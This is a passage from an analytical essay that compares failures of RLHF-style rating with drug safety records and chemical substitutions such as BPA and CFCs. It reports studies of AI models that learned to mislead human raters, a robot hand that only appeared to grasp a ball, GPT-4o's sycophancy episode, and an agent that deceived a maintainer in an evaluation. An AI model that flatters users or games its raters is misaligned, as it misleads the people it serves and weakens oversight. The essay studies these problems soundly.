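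| Medicines | Number | Withdrawn for safety | Serious action | Any safety action, including label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new, 2001–2010 | 222 | 1.4% | 32% | not counted |
| All new, 2001–2019 | 560 | 1.4% | 23% | not counted |
| Cancer, early approval, 2011–2020 | 52 | 3.8% | not given | 69% |
| Rare diseases, 1999–2018 | 214 | 0% | 14% | 69% |

The "serious" column includes safety communications in the first two rows but not in the last. Withdrawals are the easiest figure to compare across periods. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites estimated withdrawal rates of under 2% for American approvals from 1950 to 2011 and 3% for Canada and the United States from 1992 to 2011.

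Many of the serious actions involved a hazard that was already known. In the rare-disease study, 31 drugs were subject to a serious action, but for 23 of them the agency strengthened a boxed warning that the drug had carried from the start. Only eight drugs, under 4% of the drugs studied, received a boxed warning for the first time. A drug with an alarming warning may still be worth taking. The leukaemia drug Iclusig came off the market in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots, but returned two months later because the benefits outweighed the risk for the few patients who needed it.

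These counts also miss harms that nobody has found. Downing told Brennan that the study could not show whether doctors and regulators were identifying the "right number" of problems. Doernberg and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to have a first safety action. This is probably because harms are harder to detect when few people take a drug, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. A medicine that slightly raised the risk of a common disease, as trans fats did, could also go decades without a safety action.

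### Alarms that proved false

Regulators sometimes restrict things that turn out to be harmless. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, it invited industry to submit examples of this and received none it considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked more systematically, searching the literature and interviewing experts. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation or a needless scare.

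They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Their full list divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
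| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats does not operate in people. The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, the FDA's long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight caused another bad harvest.

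Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their count can't support that, because they started from alleged false alarms rather than a sample of all warnings or regulations. The count measures how often critics of regulation were right, which by their standard was four times out of 88.

That standard is also very hard to meet. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A regulator could restrict a harmless chemical for decades and the case would still count as unsettled. The rule about regulators also excludes some serious false alarms. British parents refused the MMR vaccine, but no government restricted it. The rule excludes Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for the same reason. Its maker, the successor to the company that tried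 to sell thalidomide in America, withdrew it in 1983 while facing many lawsuits over birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

If we exclude the 32 unsettled cases and count all 11 unregulated alarms as false, the share rises to 15 out of 56, or 27%. That is somewhat too high, because one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

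Hansen and Tickner openly favor precaution. They call fear of false alarms "misplaced" and suggest that industry public relations may explain why so many people believe in them. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the same European Environment Agency volume, blames much of the opposition to precaution on "vested interests". But Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list, so others can do a recount.

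A list compiled before the answers were clear is a better starting point. In the 1970s, a researcher catalogued 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971, and Allan Mazur of Syracuse University later checked how each had turned out. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from government officials or campaigners, while the amount of press coverage made no difference. With only 31 cases, the pattern could be partly luck, but at around 40% of warnings, false alarms were not "few and far between".

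### Lives lost to delay

Strict testing can also kill people by keeping good drugs from patients who need them. These deaths are even easier to overlook than false alarms, because the families seldom know that a treatment was in development.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, which sped up approvals. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 years lost to drugs that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons. For that bound, they assumed that the faster reviews were to blame for every such withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

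The benefit is less certain than it sounds. Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of selling drugs sooner and converted it into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* lists their own cautions, including that the method uses only approval dates, withdrawal dates and sales. Sales reflect what doctors and patients believed a drug was worth, and that belief may be wrong for a credence quality such as a slight effect on the heart.

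Even the upper bound on the harm may be too low. It includes Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If one in five of the 88,000 cases was fatal, and each death took away five years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of 88,000 years of life. On these figures, faster review would still save more years of life than it lost, but by a smaller margin.

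Estimates for cancer drugs also suggest that delay costs years of life. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* took 27 trials in which a treatment prolonged survival and multiplied the extra survival by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. Each year of faster development would have gained a median of 79,920 years of life worldwide per drug, about the same as giving 400,000 people an extra ten weeks each. The calculation assumes that every patient in the world would get the drug, and it includes only drugs that worked. Nobody knows beforehand which drugs will work, so faster development would also bring patients some useless or harmful ones.

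None of this excuses Massengill, since testing its elixir on animals would have taken about a month. Delay does serious harm when a test takes years and the product would save many lives in the meantime.

### Selective memory and arguments from analogy

People also choose their comparisons selectively when they argue about AI. Someone who wants to make AI sound dangerous can compare it to a chimpanzee raised in a human home, which is affectionate until it grows strong enough to maul someone. But a golden retriever is also raised in a human home, and nothing in the comparison favours one animal over the other, so the choice mostly reflects what the speaker already thought. The same objection applies to comparing AI to leaded petrol, because someone with the opposite view could have picked aspirin.

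An analogy can explain an idea or show that something is possible. Showing that it is likely requires a detailed account of how it would happen, or a full set of comparable cases, including those that weaken the argument. The counts of medicines are meant to provide such a set, but people can dispute whether medicines are the right comparison, since AI models could just as reasonably be grouped with software or new industries.

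Optimists also select cases that support their view. The Guardian's reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares pointed to Malthus's fears of overpopulation, and others cite the millennium bug, which people expected to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. But programmers spent years repairing software before that date, so the lack of widespread crashes is poor evidence that the danger wasn't real. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include ozone depletion because some writers had dismissed it as a needless scare. A disaster that people prevent can look like a false alarm. Historical records also cannot include a catastrophe that left nobody to record it.

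Those who worry about AI reply that a rare failure can matter more than all the successes if it is large enough. The swine flu vaccination shows how the reasoning works. In early 1976 a new flu strain, similar to the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth paying for whenever the chance of a pandemic exceeded

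135 / 3,900 ≈ 3.5%

The swine flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came. The vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness, Guillain–Barré syndrome, and the US government stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received it. Counting the side effects would raise the probability of a pandemic needed to justify vaccination, but Hansen and Tickner are right that the decision was not obviously wrong given what people knew in March 1976.

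The argument is stronger when losses are irreversible, because later successes cannot make up for them. But on its own, it would justify almost any precaution against even a one-in-a-billion risk if the imagined loss were big enough, and no record of safe products could count against it. Anyone who applies the argument to AI therefore still has to give reasons, other than the size of the disaster, for thinking that the failure is reasonably likely.

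### A few models with very many users

Suppose a country has 1,000 medicines with a million users each, and each medicine independently has a 1% chance of harming everyone who takes it. About ten will turn out harmful, and they will harm about 10 million people. The number will vary somewhat, but a regulator can plan for it. Now suppose there are ten AI models with 100 million users each and the same 1% chance. The average is still 10 million people harmed, but there is about a 90% chance that nobody is harmed and about a 10% chance that at least 100 million people are.

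Developers use similar methods and data, and their raters may well overlook the same things, so their models may share faults. That would make the outcome more extreme still. If the models shared all their faults, there would be a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of harm to all billion users.

We would also learn little from a clean record for ten models. Even if each had a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault, there would be about an 11% chance that none of them had one. Downing and colleagues could estimate a rate for medicines because they had 222 of them and more than a decade of records.

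The rates for medicines might also understate the risk from AI models that have passed only the raters' test, because companies have to look for harm in trials before a medicine is approved, whereas a rater mostly judges whether an answer seems good. And because the rates combine harms caused by tuning with incidental hazards, they cannot show whether training on ratings makes hidden harm more common, as Wentworth believes.

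If drugs for rare diseases are slow to reveal their harms because few people take them, a model with 100 million users should reveal a rare and striking harm quickly. A common harm that develops slowly could take longer to notice. Safety problems with medicines typically took about four years to emerge, and developers often replace a model within a year. If the next version was trained on the same kind of ratings, the harm can continue, and investigators may struggle to find a comparison group of people who haven't been using a similar model.

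## What people who rate AI answers fail to notice

Training on ratings can produce results that only look good. In an early example from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who were developing RLHF, trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers noticed this and drew thick lines in the scene to help raters judge depth.

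The hand's score rose although it grasped nothing, much as melamine raised the protein reading without adding protein. The dealers who added melamine knew they were cheating, but the program controlling the hand was far too simple to have a concept of a rater. The error came from selection, because people preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the ball and training reinforced whatever produced such clips. It was also easy to discover because anyone could look at the scene from another angle, but raters often have no second way to check a long written answer.

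### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained two small models with RLHF, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers because other people had answered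 the reading questions without a time limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 thorough tests each.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

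| Task and source of reward | Rise in raters' approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

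The share of answers that were correct barely changed. After the first kind of training, raters in the reading task gave the wrong verdict more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They were not trying less hard, since those judging programs spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's work, compared with 540 before the training. In each of the three experiments, at least 71% of the raters made more mistakes after the training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The raters were also mostly wrong in the same direction, so averaging their judgements would not have helped.

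The raters' comments help to explain why. Training had removed the mistakes that raters usually look for but left others in place. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and might start by defending one choice and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programs written by the trained coding model were harder to read, so raters relied more on running a few tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 27% of a more thorough set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the thorough set but did not pass all the rater's tests.

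Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were actually correct. Those models were right more often, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less. This points to an error in how answers were selected, because a better test removed most of the harm.

Another result fits that reading, though less firmly. The researchers tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. There may have been no sign of deception to find, or the detector may have been designed to find the wrong one.

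The size of the effect is in doubt. In 2025 other researchers reviewed the paper's code and reported on the forum LessWrong that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They accepted that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but doubted that these experiments showed how often this happens in practice. The reward for the programming tasks was also much narrower than any a developer would use on its own.

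Both models had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by 2026 standards. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the mistakes that remain are probably harder to catch in three minutes. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to current models and could be too high or too low.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

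Some evidence comes from sycophancy in a widely used model. Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

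OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the users' clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

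Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than its testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

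Massengill approved its elixir on flavour, appearance and fragrance, and a thumbs-up is a similar kind of check. OpenAI's trial with users was also weak because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just trained the model on. A held-out test has to measure something the training did not reward.

According to OpenAI, training reinforced the harmful behaviour because it earned approval. But the company called this an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so its account doesn't show how much the approval clicks contributed.

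By 2025, OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, the company's published guidelines discouraged it, and researchers had been publishing ways to measure it since at least 2023. An existing test would probably have caught the problem, which supports those who blame institutions for neglecting known harms. The episode also supports Ngo and others who trust trial and error, since ordinary use exposed the fault within three days and the company withdrew the update. This happened quickly partly because the flattery was so extreme, and milder flattery might have gone unnoticed.

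### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that milder flattery was common. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on more than 11,000 questions and statements about personal matters. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

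One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. That is still a high rate, although the comparison with people is imperfect because the researchers selected posts with that verdict and individual readers may have disagreed with it.

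Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the model to be about as sycophantic as leading products and the other to disagree. The table gives the effect of sycophancy on participants' answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

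| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed adviser | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants were 10–28% less willing to apologise or make amends after sycophantic advice. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical advice. Yet participants rated the sycophantic advice 9–15% higher, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. Some called the model "objective" or "fair".

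Warning people that advice came from AI did not protect them from its influence. In the second experiment, an AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person and others believed they came from AI. Those who believed the advice came from AI thought less of it, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The experiments took their measurements right after a single exchange, and measured intentions more than actions.

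The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, so they did not directly demonstrate a selection error. They did show that the harm comes with the appeal, which is the condition for one. Training can also turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60% of the time. Under the formula that developers commonly use, this gives the flattering answer a lead in reward of

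ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If the model starts by giving each answer half the time and the penalty on drift is β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.41/0.2), or about 7.6, so the model flatters 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, it flatters 98% of the time. In practice, other reward signals can counteract this, as OpenAI's main signal apparently did before April 2025.

### When students feel that they are learning

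Students can tell whether an AI model helped them finish their exercises, but they find out much later, if ever, whether they can do similar problems alone.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a version that gave hints but held back the answers. All the students then took a test without help. The table restates the results given in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, with the scores of the students who had no AI set at 100.

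| Help during practice | Practice score | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 227 | about 100 |

Practice scores made the ordinary chatbot look very helpful. They were higher for the better of the two chatbots, but they greatly exaggerated its value. Students could not correct these impressions because, according to Knowledge at Wharton, those who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

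Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a printed answer sheet might have done similar damage, and the harm would have had nothing to do with how OpenAI trained the model. But raters may well prefer models that give complete answers, in which case training would have contributed. The trial was not designed to separate these explanations.

A smaller study found the same gap between how students felt and how much they learned, but without a measurable fall in scores. UMass Amherst reports that Christian Rojas and colleagues encouraged 29 economics students to use AI and barred 28 others from using it. The first group became more engaged and confident, but the two groups' exam scores did not differ measurably. With so few students, the study would have reliably detected only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily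 have missed a moderate gain or loss.

Sometimes the person who rates the AI is not the one it affects, just as drivers who were happy with leaded petrol were not the only people breathing the exhaust. In another trial, researchers gave some teachers an AI assistant. Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that students found the AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. Students whose teachers had been weaker to begin with also scored lower on standardised final exams, according to FutureEd. A teacher who gave the assistant a thumbs-up for saving time would have been rating it honestly, but not on how it affected students. This harm also looks incidental, since nobody had tuned the assistant to reduce students' motivation or to do anything that clearly required reducing it.

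### The Maryland trial

In autumn 2025 the University of Maryland tested its own AI tutor before offering it to all 40,000 students. Researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the tutor to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the results for 2,379 undergraduates. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, and participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

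The way students used the tutor may explain these large losses. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and under 1% were for feedback on their own work.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, raises a serious objection. Only about 15% of the students who had access to the tutor ever used it, and around 40% of those had just one session. If the tutor affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about

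0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

A fall that large would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is not believable after a session or two with a chatbot. The tutor may have changed how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, since thirty instructors is a small sample however many students they teach. Participation also depends partly on how many activities each instructor sets. Bartanen is right that the trial is weak evidence that the tutor harmed learning. It is also weak evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it.

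### Trials that found gains

Other trials show that AI can help students learn. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the mathematics classes to spend two of their four weekly lessons using Gemini's Guided Learning, a feature meant to teach students rather than just give them answers. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs. After eight weeks, the classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

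Google was testing its own product, but it registered the plan in advance and hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. The result is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. The gain also varied widely with students' starting level. It was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation higher a student started, so a student who began one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06, and one who began one standard deviation above average would have gained about 0.45. Teachers described whole classes rushing to the lessons, so a student's enthusiasm would have been a poor guide to which group they were in.

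Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76%. Other experiments do not fit the simple rule that hints help and answers harm, which these figures and the Turkish results might suggest. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook to study for an exam. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher, and students who could use it freely did better than those who had to read by themselves first. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let undergraduates use ordinary AI products while they learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI, and the gain lasted at least a week, though the quality of their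 essays changed little.

The largest of these gains comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), in which university teachers designed their own uses of AI. Scores, mostly from supervised paper exams, rose by 0.32.

| Study | Kind of help | Effect on later test or grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot | 17% lower |
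| Bastani and colleagues | Hint-giving chatbot | No difference |
| Liu and colleagues | University's tutor, little used | −0.37 SD |
| Google and Fab AI | Lessons led by teachers | +0.26 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | AI tutor alongside a textbook | +0.23 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary AI products | +0.27 SD |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Uses designed by teachers | +0.32 SD |

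The pattern may have arisen because the Turkish students were practising a skill, and copying an answer replaced the practice. Students reading about a new subject may benefit from a clear explanation however they get it. The Turkish trial also used a model from 2023. These studies show that users' satisfaction and immediate results can look good whether learning improves, stays the same or gets worse. They do not show that AI generally harms learning.

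### What ratings do catch

Training AI on human ratings has removed a lot of harm that people can see. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. When summarising a text or answering questions about it, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when users asked it to be respectful. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

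InstructGPT invented fewer facts because raters could compare its answers with the text they were given. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study also had the source text, but it was long and they could not check every claim in three minutes. Whether raters can see a harm therefore depends partly on how much time and help they have, and developers can change both.

Expert raters can notice more. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o that its users had missed, and a microbiologist would reject advice to keep garlic oil beside the stove. But subject expertise may not be enough under time pressure. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study knew the language well and still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

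AI models can also point out faults. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and it identified hundreds of errors in training examples that raters had called flawless. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these than it did alone, and found about as many real bugs.

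Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI models debate reading questions from the same collection Wen and colleagues used, before human judges who could not see the passage. Each model argued for a different answer, and a program marked which quotations came from the text. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Checking quotations protects against one of the tricks that worked on Wen and colleagues' raters, but it would not help with claims about the world outside the passage.

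Another approach is to ask for the rating later. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models to give advice about things like what to buy, and showed raters a simulated outcome before asking for their ratings. A rater might learn, for example, that the product lacked a feature the customer needed. Models trained on these delayed ratings served people better than models trained on immediate ones. Simulation avoids a long wait, but it shows raters only the consequences that the simulator can predict.

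Real outcomes are better evidence than ratings when researchers can get them. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. In a second study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons between lesson plans written by AI models. With both kinds of evidence, researchers can check whether students learn most from the plans experts prefer.

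All these aids work best when a person or model already knows what a fault looks like. Longer reviews and better critics would probably have caught the faulty programs, but they would not have helped anyone in 1930 see what was wrong with CFCs. Waiting for real outcomes can expose an unknown hazard, but the wait may last decades if the harm is slow and common, like that of trans fats.

### Harms that remain conjecture

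Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on advice had a single exchange, so the results don't show whether sycophancy ends friendships or marriages. A small drop in willingness to apologise could do so if it were repeated over hundreds of conversations, but people may also learn to discount a model that always agrees with them.

In one trial, four sessions with a chatbot lowered Turkish students' scores on the topics they had just practised. The trial did not measure whether chatbots could cause a lasting loss of ability across a generation. Such a loss is possible and would be far more serious, but it would be hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in schools, phones and exams over the same years.

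An AI model might also game its raters deliberately, but this is conjecture. The robot hand, the misleading programs and GPT-4o's flattery can all be explained without assuming that any model planned around its raters. A more capable model could do so, and the agent that deceived a human maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation had at least some of the necessary abilities, though nobody has traced its behaviour to ratings. If a model did learn to plan around its raters, its answers might look the same as those produced by selection error, and nobody could distinguish the two from the ratings alone.

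## Whether correcting a discovered fault removes it or hides it

OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an earlier version. More often, developers try to train a fault out of a model, and Ngo and Wentworth disagree about how much of the fault this removes and how much it only hides. Similarly, some manufacturers replaced a harmful substance with another that did the same kind of harm or a new kind, which toxicologists call regrettable substitution.

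### Bisphenol A and its relatives

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard, clear plastics and the resins that line food cans. Each molecule contains two phenol rings with a carbon atom between them, and it weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* reports that studies linked BPA to cancer, diabetes and reproductive problems, and that many countries restricted it in the 2000s, especially in baby bottles. "BPA-free" labels then became common. Regulators still disagree about how much harm BPA does at ordinary doses. The European Union banned it in food packaging from 2025, while the FDA has long considered it safe for that use.

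The most common replacements for bisphenol A (BPA) are bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF), which have the same two phenol rings and differ only in what connects them. Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies, most of them done only in laboratory dishes, and found that both replacements affect hormones in the same ways as BPA and are roughly as potent. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* gives average oestrogenic potencies of 1.07 for BPF and 0.32 for BPS, where BPA is 1. At the same intake, replacing BPA with BPS would cut the oestrogenic effect by about two-thirds and replacing it with BPF would slightly increase it, but both products could be labelled "BPA-free".

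Even the lower figure for BPS is not very reassuring. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* concludes that BPS is probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system, though milder in some other ways, such as DNA damage.

Manufacturers had good reason to choose close relatives of BPA, because bisphenol molecules link into plastic at their phenol groups, and a similar molecule can do the same job. But the phenol groups also help the molecule bind to oestrogen receptors. Customers were checking only for BPA, so a manufacturer could satisfy them without changing the part of the molecule that caused concern.

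Testing BPA replacements for imitation of oestrogen would have been an improvement, but a replacement can also do harm by blocking oestrogen, as another relative of BPA, fluorene-9-bisphenol, does. *Fluorene-9-bisphenol is anti-oestrogenic and may cause adverse pregnancy outcomes in mice* reports that the chemical leaked from plastic bottles into drinking water, and that it harmed pregnancies in mice at 2 mg per kilogram of body weight every three days. Standard studies of BPA had found no reproductive harm in rats and mice at 50 mg/kg a day, about 75 times as much. Results from different experiments are hard to compare, but the replacement may be much worse in this respect.

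A replacement can also look safer only because few people have studied it. *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates* notes that researchers know much less about the effects of the substitutes than about the effects of BPA.

### From CFCs to HFCs

After the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not destroy ozone as CFCs do. But their carbon–fluorine bonds absorb infrared radiation, so they warm the climate. HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, causes about 1,500 times as much warming over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

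Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12 causes about 12,500 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, and far more than the HFC that replaced it. Switching therefore helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. HFCs became a growing problem because the world kept buying more refrigerators and air conditioners. This kind of hazard had been known since 1975, when the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs trap heat. But the Montreal Protocol was originally meant to protect ozone, and governments did not add limits on HFCs until 2016, when they agreed to cut HFC use by at least 80% by the late 2040s.

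### Repairs that worked

Many household refrigerators now use isobutane, which contains no chlorine or fluorine and breaks down in the air within days. Isobutane is flammable, a danger Midgley was trying to avoid. But a household refrigerator needs less than 150 grams of it, and engineers know how to prevent leaks and sparks. They replaced a hazard that had taken 45 years to discover with one they could test for and control.

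When they stopped using BPA, some manufacturers gave up all bisphenols. *Tetramethyl Bisphenol F* lists polypropylene and polyethylene among the alternatives. Neither plastic contains phenol rings, so neither can mimic oestrogen the way BPA does, although additives in them might.

These repairs worked better because people knew what caused the harm and removed it. Once chemists understood that chlorine destroys ozone, they could rule out every long-lived gas containing chlorine, including ones nobody had made yet, whereas a ban on BPA rules out only BPA.

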